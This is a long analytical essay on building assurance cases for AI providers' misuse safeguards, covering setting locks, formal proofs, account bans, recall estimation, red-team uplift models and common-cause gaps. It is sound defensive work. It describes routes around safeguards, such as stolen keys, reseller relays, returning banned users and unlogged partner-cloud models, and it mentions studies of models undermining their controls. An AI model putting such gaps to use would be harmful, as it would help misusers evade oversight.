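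No proof of this kind shows that a lock works, because a program can read every request without crashing and still accept the forbidden ones. A provider could probably adapt the method by writing its rule as an assertion immediately before the point where a request goes to the model, then trying to prove that the assertion never fails. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology report, says that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its written specification. This is closer to what a lock needs, because the proof covers correct behavior as well as the absence of crashes.

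A successful proof would cover every possible request to the program, up to some size, however strange or hostile. That is much stronger than 3/n. It would not cover:

- an endpoint or a partner's cloud that runs a different program
- errors that arise when a server handles many requests at once, if the proof models one at a time, as the 239 proofs do
- exemptions that the rule itself allows
- a mismatch between the setting and the model's behaviour, such as the forced tool call that skips reasoning.

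Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says that tests support "exists" claims and proofs support "forall" claims. A failed test reveals a bug that anyone can inspect, but a proof can be worthless if there is a mistake in the definitions, the model of the computer or the proof checker. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and say which properties they verified. That would be a good rule for assurance cases too. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, similarly argue on the blog of a company that sells verification that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes deciding what to prove and on what assumptions.

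### A proof in use at Amazon

Amazon has already proved properties of something very similar to a lock. Its cloud service has an authorisation engine that decides, about a billion times a second, whether to allow or deny a request under the customer's rules. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Amazon staff, describes how the team replaced this engine with a version whose code they had proved to match a formal specification. They also proved 52 statements about the specification, including that the engine denies a request if any rule forbids it, whatever the other rules allow.

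The work took four years. The new engine needed about 11,600 lines of specification and proof for 2,751 lines of program code. The proof also relied on 1,557 lines of descriptions of how standard software libraries behave, which were assumed without proof.

The most useful lesson for AI providers is that a specification can be wrong even when the code matches it. Throughout 2023, Amazon ran the new engine alongside the old one on real traffic and compared their decisions. Some differed because the specification, which the new code matched, had missed some subtleties of the old engine's behaviour. Amazon went through eight versions before the two engines agreed on a full run of 10¹⁵ decisions, and it reports that the launch in 2024 went without incident.

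Even if all 10¹⁵ clean comparisons were independent, the upper bound on the error rate would be 3 in 10¹⁵, which would allow about one mistake every four days at a billion decisions a second. Amazon has reason to expect fewer mistakes than that because of the proof, and the comparisons give it reason to trust the specification.

### The gap between the setting and the harm

Even if the provider has done all of this and has perfect evidence that nobody can run the model with reasoning off, it has not shown that the lock prevents any cyberattacks.

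Ciliberto and colleagues call the missing condition "adequacy", meaning that if the system's records are accurate and satisfy the rules, the world is safe. They note that an agent trying to get as much as it can within the rules will seek out actions that the rules allow but the intended protection should prevent. People who misuse AI models do the same. No test of the lock can establish adequacy, because every such test ends when the API refuses the setting.

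Red teams, people a provider pays to attack its own system, can produce some evidence. Clymer and colleagues propose a method for misuse safeguards in general that would also work for a single lock. Experts write a set of harmful requests, the red team tries to get useful answers to them, and the provider records how many requests the team fulfils and how long it takes.

Suppose a red team fulfils 60 of 100 harmful requests in a week without the lock. If a similar team fulfils 55 with the lock, the lock is nearly useless, but if it fulfils only 15, the lock matters a lot. Both teams need the same skills, time and incentives, and the team facing the lock has to know about it and be free to change its approach. If the provider only replays old attacks that used the locked setting, they will all fail, and the lock will seem far more effective than it is.

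Clymer and colleagues then convert the results into a delay. Suppose an amateur's project would take 30 days with an unprotected model, and the safeguards add three days. In their calculation, the amateur's chance of success after 33 days is the same as it would have been after 30 days without safeguards. A three-day delay stops only people who would give up during those three days, while a six-month delay might stop nearly all of them. They call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", which is fair. It assumes, for example, that people make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, although a lock may lead them to change their plan.

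Misuse rates before and after a lock are more realistic evidence, because the people involved are real. OpenAI's finding that its early limits on output length had little effect on policy violations is an example. As with preserved thinking, exempt accounts can help to separate the lock's effect from that of other changes:

| | Misuse per 100,000 accounts, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with the lock | 50 | 20 |
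| Exempt accounts | 50 | 40 |

In this invented case, misuse fell by 30 among the locked accounts but also by 10 among the exempt ones, so the lock probably accounts for about 20 of that drop. That estimate could be too high if some people moved from locked accounts to exempt ones.

Some catastrophes are so rare that a provider may have no incidents to compare from before and after it introduced a lock. If it expects one serious attempt every ten years, a year without one is very little evidence that the lock works, so the provider has to depend on red teams and expert judgement.

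### What would defeat the argument

The evidence for a lock describes the system on the day someone collected that evidence. One claim in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues is that the developer will keep its safeguards in place. They support this with the developer's commitments and the judgement that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. For a lock, the more likely danger is that an engineer inside the company changes something for an unrelated reason and disables the lock.

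| Change | How it defeats the argument | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A new endpoint or cloud platform | Requests may reach the model without the check | Running the tests on the new route before launch |
| An exempt account | The rule no longer holds for every served request | Searching the logs of exempt accounts too, and counting exemptions in the claim |
| A changed default | Requests that leave the setting blank now get the forbidden value | Checking the settings the model receives |
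| A new version of the model | The lock may hold, but the 2% figure describes the old version | Repeating the evaluation |

The changed default is the easiest to miss. Suppose the API rejects any request that sets reasoning to "off", and turns reasoning on when a request leaves the setting out. An engineer who wants faster answers changes that default to "off". The API still rejects the same requests, so every test of a forbidden setting passes. But all the customers who leave the setting out, including the homework firm, are now using the model in a way the provider never evaluated. A test that leaves the setting out and checks whether the model reasoned would reveal the problem.

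A provider that exempts some accounts from the lock can still use the argument if it narrows its claim to exclude them. It then needs a separate argument for the exempt accounts, probably based on monitoring and the threat of a ban.

Contracts also limit how much work a change creates. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that when developers replace one part of a system, they should need to re-establish only the affected contracts and the evidence that depends on them. If the provider adds a cloud platform, it has to test the lock there, but the model's evaluation remains valid if the platform runs the same version. If the provider releases a new model, it has to repeat the evaluation and confirm that the lock applies to the new name, but it can keep the proof of any unchanged code. The route tests use few enough resources to run every hour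 and after every software update, so a provider with a complete inventory could find most failures of a lock before many customers do.

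## What bans prove in an assurance case

A provider can test a lock by sending a forbidden request along every route to the model. It has no equivalent test for bans, because it doesn't have a list of everyone who is breaking its rules. The figures providers publish include only the people they caught.

### What a ban count leaves out

Bans of Claude accounts rose from 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 to 11.4 million in the next six months, the latest figure in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*. An assurance case needs to know recall, the share of all real violators that detection finds, and nobody can work that out from these totals. Several quite different histories would produce the same rise. In this table, everything is invented except the ban totals it has to match:

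| What changed | Violating accounts, July–December 2025 | Violating accounts, January–June 2026 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| More abuse | 2.9 million | 22.8 million | 50% in both periods |
| Better detection | 15.2 million | 15.2 million | Up from about 10% to 75% |
| Wider counting | 2.9 million | 2.9 million | 50% in both periods |

In the last row, the extra 9.95 million bans are for reasons other than misuse, such as breaches of Anthropic's commercial terms.

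The totals also count accounts, not people. Suppose 100,000 people each open a new account three days after every ban. If the provider takes 21 days to find them each time, each person gets about 7.5 bans in six months, and the provider reports 750,000. If it cuts the detection time to one day, each person gets 45 bans and the total is 4.5 million, although the number of violators hasn't changed.

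Threat reports have a similar limitation. A published case proves that at least one such operation took place and that the provider found it. A provider with 40 published cases might have missed four others or 4,000.

A useful claim about bans therefore has to state which harm it covers, what share of the people responsible the provider finds, and over what period. For example, a provider might claim that it finds at least 70% of the people who use its model for romance scams within 14 days, and that most of them stay off the service for a month after being banned. This claim is weaker than one about a lock, which covers every request, and the provider can't derive it from code, so it has to measure how people behave.

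### A safety case that counts bans as delay

Clymer and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of how bans could fit into a safety case. They imagine a developer whose model could help someone cause serious harm. The developer therefore needs a safety case that rests on safeguards, which Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls a control safety case.

The developer wants to show that the model doesn't raise the risk of one kind of large-scale harm above a stated threshold. The case covers only novices, meaning people who have little relevant experience, have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on the attempt. So it wouldn't cover the state espionage teams or organised criminals in the threat reports.

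The developer measures the safeguards in two separate tests:

1. **The main test.** A red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, with all the safeguards on except bans. When the system would have banned a tester, it tells them so, adds time to their score and lets them carry on.
2. **The ban test.** A different red team tries to get past the developer's identity checks and open new accounts. The time this takes determines how much the developer adds to a tester's score for each ban in the main test.

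The tests are separate because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses, and the results would vary more. The added time still gives testers a reason to avoid bans, as a real attacker would.

Suppose a tester needs 20 days to get 30 requests past the classifiers, and the system would have banned them five times along the way. If the ban test shows that getting a new account takes two days, the bans add 10 days, for a total of 30 days. If getting a new account takes an hour, the bans add only five hours, and nearly all the protection comes from the classifiers. The ban test in effect measures g, the number of days a banned person needs to regain access.

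The ban test's weak point is that testers can't break the law. They can't use stolen API keys, for example, although the hacktivist in Anthropic's September report used only stolen keys. The developer asks experts to adjust the result for illegal methods, so part of the estimate is their judgement about the methods criminals use most. Clymer and colleagues also think the developer needs to run the test only once for each set of identity checks. That seems optimistic, since the supply of stolen keys and resold accounts can change while the checks stay the same.

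The main test probably misses some real bans too, because it doesn't reproduce tips from other companies or weeks of work by investigators. This error is safer, since it makes the safeguards look weaker than they are.

### From delay to risk

The next step converts the delay into a change in risk, using what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. These are its parts, with some of the symbols renamed:

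- N is the number of attempts per year, and L is the average damage from a successful one.
- w(t) describes how long people keep trying, as a distribution over t, the number of days they spend before they stop.
- s₀(t), s₁(t) and s₂(t) are the chances of success after t days with no model, with an unprotected model and with a protected model.

The annual risks without the model and with the protected model are:

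R₀ = N × L × ∫ s₀(t) w(t) dt

R₂ = N × L × ∫ s₂(t) w(t) dt

The uplift, or the risk that the protected model adds, is R₂ − R₀.

Experts estimate most of these quantities, but s₂ comes from the red team. Let q be the number of harmful requests a person makes per day with an unprotected model, and let E(k) be the extra time it takes to get k requests past the safeguards, including the time lost to bans. Then:

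s₂(k/q + E(k)) = s₁(k/q)

With the tester's numbers and one request a day, 30 requests take 30 days plus 30 days of evasion, so s₂(60) = s₁(30). (Clymer and colleagues treat E(k) as a distribution, because some people evade safeguards faster than others.)

The published formula for R₀ mistakenly uses s₁, the curve for the unprotected model, although the paper defines a separate curve, s₀, for having no model. Safeguards only slow people down, so R₂ could never exceed an R₀ calculated this way. The uplift would always be zero or negative and every model would pass, which can't be the intention. The version above uses s₀ instead.

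Here is an invented example with 100 attempts a year, in which the safeguards double the time that everything takes:

| Days before the person stops | Share of attempts | Success with no model | Success with unprotected model | Success with protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 60 | 30% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 120 | 20% | 3% | 15% | 6% |
| **Successes per year** | | **0.9** | **5.8** | **2.05** |

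The protected model adds 1.15 successes a year, compared with 4.9 for the unprotected model. The formula as printed would give 2.05 − 5.8 = −3.75, which wrongly implies that releasing the model makes the world safer.

The developer can also use the model to estimate how much the bans contribute. Without the 10 days of ban delay, the tester's 30 requests would take 50 days instead of 60. If every attempt sped up by the same proportion and the success curve were straight between the known points, there would be about 2.8 successes a year instead of 2.05. The bans therefore prevent about 0.75 successes a year in this example, a figure that is much more informative for an assurance case than the number of accounts closed.

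All of this assumes that safeguards only use up an attacker's time. It leaves out the chance that the developer reports an attacker to the police, leading to an arrest, so the model may understate the effect of enforcement.

### One month to respond

Safeguards that work on the day of release can fail later, because many more people start looking for ways around them. The developer in the example therefore promises to keep the red team working after release and to act within one month if risk is forecast to exceed the threshold. It could repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model.

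Clymer and colleagues tested the one-month rule with a simulation in which somebody publishes a method that defeats all the safeguards at once. Even with full access to the model, people needed time to finish their attempts. The risk crossed the threshold after about three months, so a month was short enough in that simulation. Clymer and colleagues say the one-month figure is arbitrary and would be too slow if a person could cause large-scale harm within days.

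They also accept that this kind of case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm, and they leave fast harms as an open question. The method helps little with scams and network intrusions, which are already hard to prevent with bans. If an attacker needs only three answers and the first ban comes after the fifth suspicious request, the bans add no delay.

### Measuring what detection misses

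Red-teaming shows how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, but not what share of real violators the provider finds or how quickly it finds them. The provider could measure both in several ways.

The most direct way to estimate recall is to plant test accounts that behave like violators, without telling the enforcement team. If the provider bans 35 of 50 planted accounts within 30 days, its estimated recall is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. The main difficulty is making the accounts realistic, since a tester can't defraud anybody and may not know how the best fraudsters work. The staff who build the detection system also shouldn't see the test material in advance. Clymer and colleagues recommend the same for their set of harmful requests, to stop developers from fitting the safeguards to the test.

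Another option is to review a random sample of unflagged accounts. In the earlier example of 10 million accounts, the system flags 9,500 of the 10,000 malicious ones. The other 500 are among about 9.94 million unflagged accounts, or about one in 20,000. If reviewers check 10,000 of these unflagged accounts at random, they will probably find no malicious ones.

That result would still be useful. A clean sample of 10,000 means, by the 3/n rule, that at most about 0.03% of the unflagged accounts, or 3,000 accounts, are malicious. The provider's recall would then be at least 76%, provided that the reviewers can recognise violators.

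For a rare harm, the same work proves almost nothing. If there are only 100 malicious accounts and the provider has found 95, a sample of 10,000 accounts with no malicious ones in it still can't rule out another 3,000, so the lower bound on recall is about 3%. Sampling is also difficult where the provider promises customers that its staff won't normally read their data, and it can't be done in the usual way for customers with zero data retention.

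If providers published their detection times, a distribution would be more informative than an average. Suppose a provider finds 90 violators after one day each and 10 after 131 days. The average is 14 days, but a tenth of the violators had access for more than four months. Tracking everyone whose violations began in the same month would be even better. If the provider is still finding January's violators in December, it probably missed many of them for most of the year.

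The share of banned people who return is harder to measure, because the provider can count only the ones it recognises. A measured return rate of 5% could mean that 95% stay away or that most come back unnoticed. OpenAI reportedly found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after police had released the attacker's name. The provider could get a better estimate by having the people behind the planted accounts try to return after their bans, which would repeat the ban test on the live service.

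### Estimating the total from two channels

Capture-recapture can estimate the number of violators without finding them all. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch another batch and see how many have marks. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake.

A provider could do the same with two ways of finding violators, such as a classifier and tips from outside. Suppose the classifier finds 400 violators, the tips identify 100, and 40 people are in both groups. The classifier found 40 of the 100 people in the tips, so its recall is probably about 40%. If 400 is 40% of the total, there are about 1,000 violators:

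estimated total = (400 × 100) ÷ 40 = 1,000

| | In the tips | Not in the tips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the classifier | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Missed by the classifier | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The provider has found 460 different people, and an estimated 540 remain unfound. The 95% interval for the total is very roughly 770 to 1,230, counting only the uncertainty due to chance.

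The bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the two channels are independent. Careless violators are easier for both a classifier and an outside investigator to find, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. In the extreme case, there might be another 2,000 careful violators whom neither channel can find. The counts of 400, 100 and 40 would be the same, but the real total would be 3,000, and the provider would have found 15% of violators instead of 46%.

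The estimate can also be too high. This happens if the classifier covers only the API and most tips concern the chat service, because the overlap will then be small however good both channels are. It also happens if the provider fails to notice that two accounts belong to one person.

Bans can also make the overlap between the two channels artificially small. If the classifier leads to a ban on Monday, nobody will find that person still using the service on Friday. The provider can avoid this by running both channels on the same stored records or by checking each tip against its list of banned users. It also has to exclude tips based on its own information, which would make the overlap artificially large.

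As a simpler version of this, a provider could immediately publish the share of violators reported by outsiders that it had already found. This would reveal nothing about its detection methods, and it would be the first public estimate of recall from real cases. It would probably overestimate recall, because violators whom outsiders notice are likely to be easier to find.

### The UK principles

These measurements could fit into the framework in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, where the UK government's AI Security Institute describes five steps for testing any misuse safeguard. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which several of the institute's researchers helped to write, applies the steps to an example.

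The developer first turns its policy into a requirement and states its assumptions and which attackers it has in mind. In the institute's example, a rule that users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards make users unable to carry out such attacks. A ban can't meet that requirement as worded, because it usually comes too late to stop the first answers. For bans, the requirement has to include a share and a time limit, as the claim about romance scams does.

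Next, the developer lists its safeguards. The institute sorts these into those that keep people out of the system, those that stop people inside it from getting harmful help, and those that keep the other two groups working over time. Bans and identity checks belong to the first group. But the provider usually bans people based on what they do inside the system, so a faulty classifier can weaken the bans as well.

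The third step is to gather evidence, for instance by having red teams test the safeguards all together or one at a time. The institute wants third parties to collect some of this evidence or assess what the developer collected. The developer plans regular retests, then decides whether everything together is good enough. The institute also sees value in sharing the reasoning with outsiders and publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

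These principles are sensible but general, and they don't specify how high recall should be. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* is more specific. It recommends that companies report whether safeguards are adequate for each major way of offering a model, instead of once per model. This matters for bans because monitoring differs widely between platforms and contracts. A provider with 80% recall on its own API and 20% on a partner's cloud shouldn't report an average, since violators can choose the partner's cloud.

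The same report calls for error rates on harmless prompts. An assurance case for bans similarly needs the rate at which the provider bans honest customers, because a provider could reach 100% recall by banning everyone.

### What outside evaluators could check

Outsiders can test a lock with an ordinary account, but they need the provider's cooperation to measure recall. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting independent evaluators work inside their companies, though not specifically to examine bans.

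Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

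If that access extends to enforcement records, an evaluator could:

- separate the 11.4 million bans by reason, and estimate how many different people they represent
- review a random sample of bans and rejected appeals
- plant test accounts without warning the enforcement team
- compare the lists from two detection channels
- work out the time from the first violation to the ban.

None of this requires new technology, and most of it would take a small team weeks. Anthropic's agreement with the consultancy Accenture may be the best opportunity, because it includes testing safeguards. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says evaluators inside a company can verify that it is keeping its safety commitments, but acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what information those evaluators should have.

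Redactions could limit what the public learns. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on a different subject, that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions and describe how these depended on the missing evidence. Anthropic would have a good reason to redact details of how it detects violators, but much less reason to redact an overall recall figure.

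OpenAI's programme is less relevant here because its first assessments don't focus on customers' accounts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that they focus on models "during training and internal use". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They are to examine alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring.

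The individual assignments fit that description. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of a particular type, and Goodfire will study how models work internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people have four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. This work is valuable, but it would not show whether OpenAI finds fraudsters or keeps them out.

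The pilot also appears to give assessors much more restricted access than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI lets its evaluators publicly explain the limits of their work, including any questions they couldn't assess. They can also say when OpenAI declines to confirm something its employees told them. An evaluator of bans would need the same rights, because its most important finding might be that the provider has never tried to estimate its recall.

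## A worked example that uses both methods

The provider in this example and all its numbers are invented. It sells access to a model that can hold spoken conversations. Some people use the model for adviser fraud, in which a scammer poses as a real financial adviser, talks to a victim by phone for weeks and then persuades them to transfer their savings. The provider has a lock that limits customers to a few preset voices, so nobody can use the model to copy the adviser's voice from a recording. It also has a team that looks for scammers and bans them.

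**Claim:** Adviser fraud that uses the provider's models succeeds no more than five times a year.

The argument for the claim is a short calculation:

1. Scammers make 200 attempts a year.
2. The lock ends 70% of them, because those scammers need the adviser's own voice. That leaves 60.
3. The fraud needs 30 days of access, and the provider takes 10 days on average to detect a scammer. The chance of lasting 30 days is exp(−30/10), or about 5%.
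4. About three of the 60 attempts succeed.

The 70% has to be the share of scammers who give up, not the share whose first request fails, because some of those whose first request fails will find that a preset voice works well enough. Neither method would be enough alone, since 60 attempts would succeed with only the lock and 10 with only the bans.

Three successes a year is an average, so even if every number is right, there is about an 8% chance of more than five in a given year. The claim should therefore be about the expected number, as it is in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. To be 95% sure of having no more than five in a given year, a provider would have to lower the average to about 2.6.

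### The sub-claims

| Sub-claim (illustrative) | Assumption | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scammers make at most 200 attempts a year | The provider's cases and banks' fraud reports give a fair picture of the total | A capture-recapture estimate from the two lists | Somebody starts selling a ready-made fraud kit |
| The lock ends 70% of attempts | Every route has the lock, and these scammers can't manage with a preset voice | Tests on every route; red teams with and without the lock | An unlocked route, or victims who trust a preset voice |
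| An attempt needs 30 days of access | Victims don't pay sooner | Timelines of past cases from banks and police | A more persuasive model |
| Detection takes 10 days on average | Every scammer has the same chance of detection each day | Planted test accounts | Scammers the provider can't detect at all |
| A ban ends the attempt | Banned scammers can't regain access | A red team that tries to open new accounts | Stolen keys and reseller relays |
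| The lock and the detection don't fail together | They have no weakness in common | A search for routes that lack both | An old model on a partner's cloud |

Safety engineers call the entries in the last column defeaters. Under the approach in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a finished case includes the answered defeaters, so readers can see which doubts someone has already investigated.

All six sub-claims have to be true. If the provider is 95% confident in each, and they are independent, its confidence in the whole argument is only about 74%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this approach to a fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each of its seven components. They caution that this result depends on the argument's chain-like structure,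 and that several different arguments for the same claim might give more confidence.

### Testing the numbers

If the lock fails and nobody notices, all 200 attempts can go ahead. Bans still stop 95% of them, so 10 succeed. If the lock works but detection slows to 30 days on average, an account's chance of lasting 30 days rises to 37%, and 22 of the 60 attempts succeed.

A more persuasive model could do as much damage without any fault in the safeguards. If it won a victim's trust in 10 days instead of 30, the number of successful attempts would again be 22. The provider therefore has to redo the calculation for each new model, even if the lock and the enforcement team work as before.

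If the provider can never detect 10% of the 60 scammers, those six succeed, along with about three of the other 54. The claim fails if more than about 3.5% of the scammers, or about two people, are undetectable. To rule out a share that high with 95% confidence, the provider would need to plant about 85 realistic test accounts and detect every one.

Returning scammers are a bigger problem, because a ban leaves most of their work intact. They still have the victim's phone number, their notes and the victim's trust. A scammer who needs 30 days of access can expect about three bans along the way. If b is the chance of coming back after each ban, then:

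chance of eventually succeeding = exp(−(1 − b)h/d)

This gives the following numbers of successes among the 60 attempts:

| Chance of coming back after each ban | Detection in 5 days | Detection in 10 days | Detection in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 | 3 | 22 |
| 50% | 3 | 13 | 36 |
| 90% | 33 | 44 | 54 |
| 100% | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The claim depends more on the return rate than on the speed of detection. Even detection that takes 30 days stops most of the scammers if none of them come back, but if they all come back, no detection speed stops those who are patient enough. With detection at the planned 10 days, the claim fails once the chance of coming back exceeds about 17%.

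The provider could make each ban undo some of the scammers' work by telling the victim's bank what it knows, so that the bank can warn the victim. The average attempt takes 39 days if scammers come back three days after every ban and carry on with the same victim, but it would take about 248 days if they had to start again with a new victim each time.

Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by how much they affect the argument, how likely they are to be true and how much work they would take to resolve. By that standard, the provider should first investigate whether banned operators return, since threat reports describe some who were back within days.

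### One gap that defeats both methods

The calculation treats the lock and the detection as independent. Suppose 5% of attempts reach the model by a route without the lock, and 5% by a route without logs. Multiplying the two gives 0.25%, so one attempt every two years would meet neither safeguard. But if the unlocked route is also the unlogged one, 5% of attempts, or 10 a year, would meet neither.

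The mistake is tempting because multiplying failure rates makes weak safeguards look very reliable when combined. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures were independent, all ten would fail together only once in ten billion times.

Nuclear engineers learned to distrust this kind of calculation. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) cites the Fukushima Daiichi power plant, where one tsunami knocked out the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, considers common-cause failures a significant reason why safety systems are unavailable when needed.

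Engineers often describe the problem with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause that disables the whole group. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), typical values for well-designed backup equipment are about 1% to 10%, and they are higher when the components share their surroundings, design or maintenance. If each safeguard misses a share p of attempts, and β is the beta factor, then:

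share that meets neither safeguard = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 5%, the results are:

| Beta factor | Share of attempts that meets neither safeguard | Attempts a year, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.7% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.6% | 5.1 |
| 100% | 5% | 10 |

Even a beta factor of 10% nearly triples the joint failure rate.

There is some evidence that a fixed rule and a detector that uses judgement miss different things. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards on 560 actions by AI agents that ought to be blocked. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of them and an AI judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, much more than the expected 1.1%.

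This is a good reason to combine a lock with monitoring instead of adding a second classifier. But in Yang's test, both safeguards covered every action and nobody was trying to get past them, whereas a scammer will look for a route that neither covers.

An older model on another company's cloud is an obvious candidate. The provider may have built the lock only for newer models, and the cloud company may not keep records. Claude Opus 4.8 on Amazon's cloud comes close to this. It lacks Anthropic's lock on reasoning records, and AWS's *Data retention* explains that Amazon's cloud doesn't retain the content of requests to it, whatever setting the customer chooses. The model still has other safeguards, and Amazon may run automated checks as requests arrive, but investigators can't search past requests for a pattern.

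Newer models are better protected because Amazon normally keeps all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days. But AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* confirms that Amazon doesn't share the stored content with the model's provider. Anthropic therefore depends on Amazon to notice a slow pattern on Bedrock, and it would be harder to connect a suspicious Amazon account with one on Anthropic's own API.

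The gap may also stay open longer than the provider plans. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that partner-operated platforms set their own retirement dates, so a model can remain available there after Anthropic withdraws it from its own API.

The invented provider expects three scammers a year to succeed even without such gaps, and its limit is five. If three more find a route with no lock and no logs, the total rises to six and the claim is false.

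### How each method improves the other

Each request the lock refuses gives investigators a clue. Suppose the provider has a million accounts, 200 of which belong to adviser scammers. Over a year, the lock refuses requests from 9,000 accounts that try to copy a voice. Of these, 180 belong to scammers, of whom 140 then give up and 40 carry on with a preset voice.

A refusal alone would be a bad reason for a ban, because 98% of the accounts that get refusals are honest. But investigators who start with those accounts need to check about 50 to find each scammer, instead of 5,000. If this halves the average detection time for the 40 scammers who carry on, the expected number of successes falls from three to about one.

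Refusals can also warn a provider of a larger attack. Anthropic describes an AI company that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. A provider that quickly investigates failed requests like these may be able to act before the campaign starts.

Investigations can in turn show the provider what to lock next. Suppose its team studies 50 banned scam accounts and finds that 30 had turned off the spoken notice that the caller is an AI. Only 1% of other voice customers turn it off. The provider locks the notice on, and half of the scammers who relied on turning it off give up. This reduces the number of attempts from 60 to 42, and about two of those 42 succeed.

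Anthropic introduced its lock on reasoning records for a similar reason, to block a common technique in distillation campaigns. But scammers who escape detection may use different settings from the scammers investigators catch, so the next lock could miss them too.

A lock can also preserve the evidence that bans depend on. If a customer has turned off data retention on Amazon's cloud, Amazon refuses that customer's requests to Fable 5 and 5.1, apart from approved exceptions. Using those models therefore normally leaves a record for investigators.

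According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, since October 2026 companies that resell Claude or build platforms on it have been able to tell Anthropic which end customer each request is for. Like OpenAI's safety identifiers, this lets the provider block one person without blocking the whole company, but it won't help with a reseller relay that deliberately hides its customers.

### When to revise the case or restrict access

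Assurance cases go out of date, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises work on AI alignment for rarely treating safety cases as something to maintain throughout a system's life. One remedy is to decide in advance which measurements would change the conclusion. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), does part of this, since OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard and "an efficacy threshold".

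The invented provider can work out its thresholds from the same calculation. In this table, the third column shows the value at which the expected number of successes reaches about four, and the last shows where it reaches about five, if nothing else changes:

| Figure to monitor (illustrative) | Value in the case | Revise the case | Restrict access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | 270 | 335 |
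| Attempts the lock ends | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Days of access the fraud needs | 30 | 27 | 25 |
| Average days to detection | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Scammers who are undetectable | 0% | 2% | 3.5% |
| Chance of coming back after a ban | 0% | 10% | 17% |

Small problems can add up. If the lock ends only 60% of attempts and detection takes 11 days, 5.2 attempts succeed even though neither figure has reached its value in the last column. The provider should therefore recalculate the total whenever a figure changes.

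The margins are also too narrow for the provider to measure easily. If it plants 50 test accounts and detects them after 10 days on average, the true average could plausibly be from about 7.7 to 13.5 days. To be confident of staying under 12 days with a test of that size, it would have to measure an average of about 8.9 days or less. If the measured average is higher, the provider should plant more accounts or make a weaker claim.

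Some events call for action without any calculation:

- **The API serves a forbidden request.** The provider should close that route until it has repaired the lock.
- **Banks report three successful frauds in one quarter.** If the case is right, the chance of this is only about 4%.
- **Refusals suddenly fall by half.** Scammers may have given up, or the lock may have stopped working. A test on every route would help to show which.
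- **A fraud succeeds in a way the case didn't consider**, for instance in two days instead of 30.

The last item has a precedent in physics. In September 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. Sakharov (2026) recounts in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* that the flow was far greater than in the worst incident an earlier risk analysis had considered credible. The accident led to a reassessment of the danger and changes to the protective systems.

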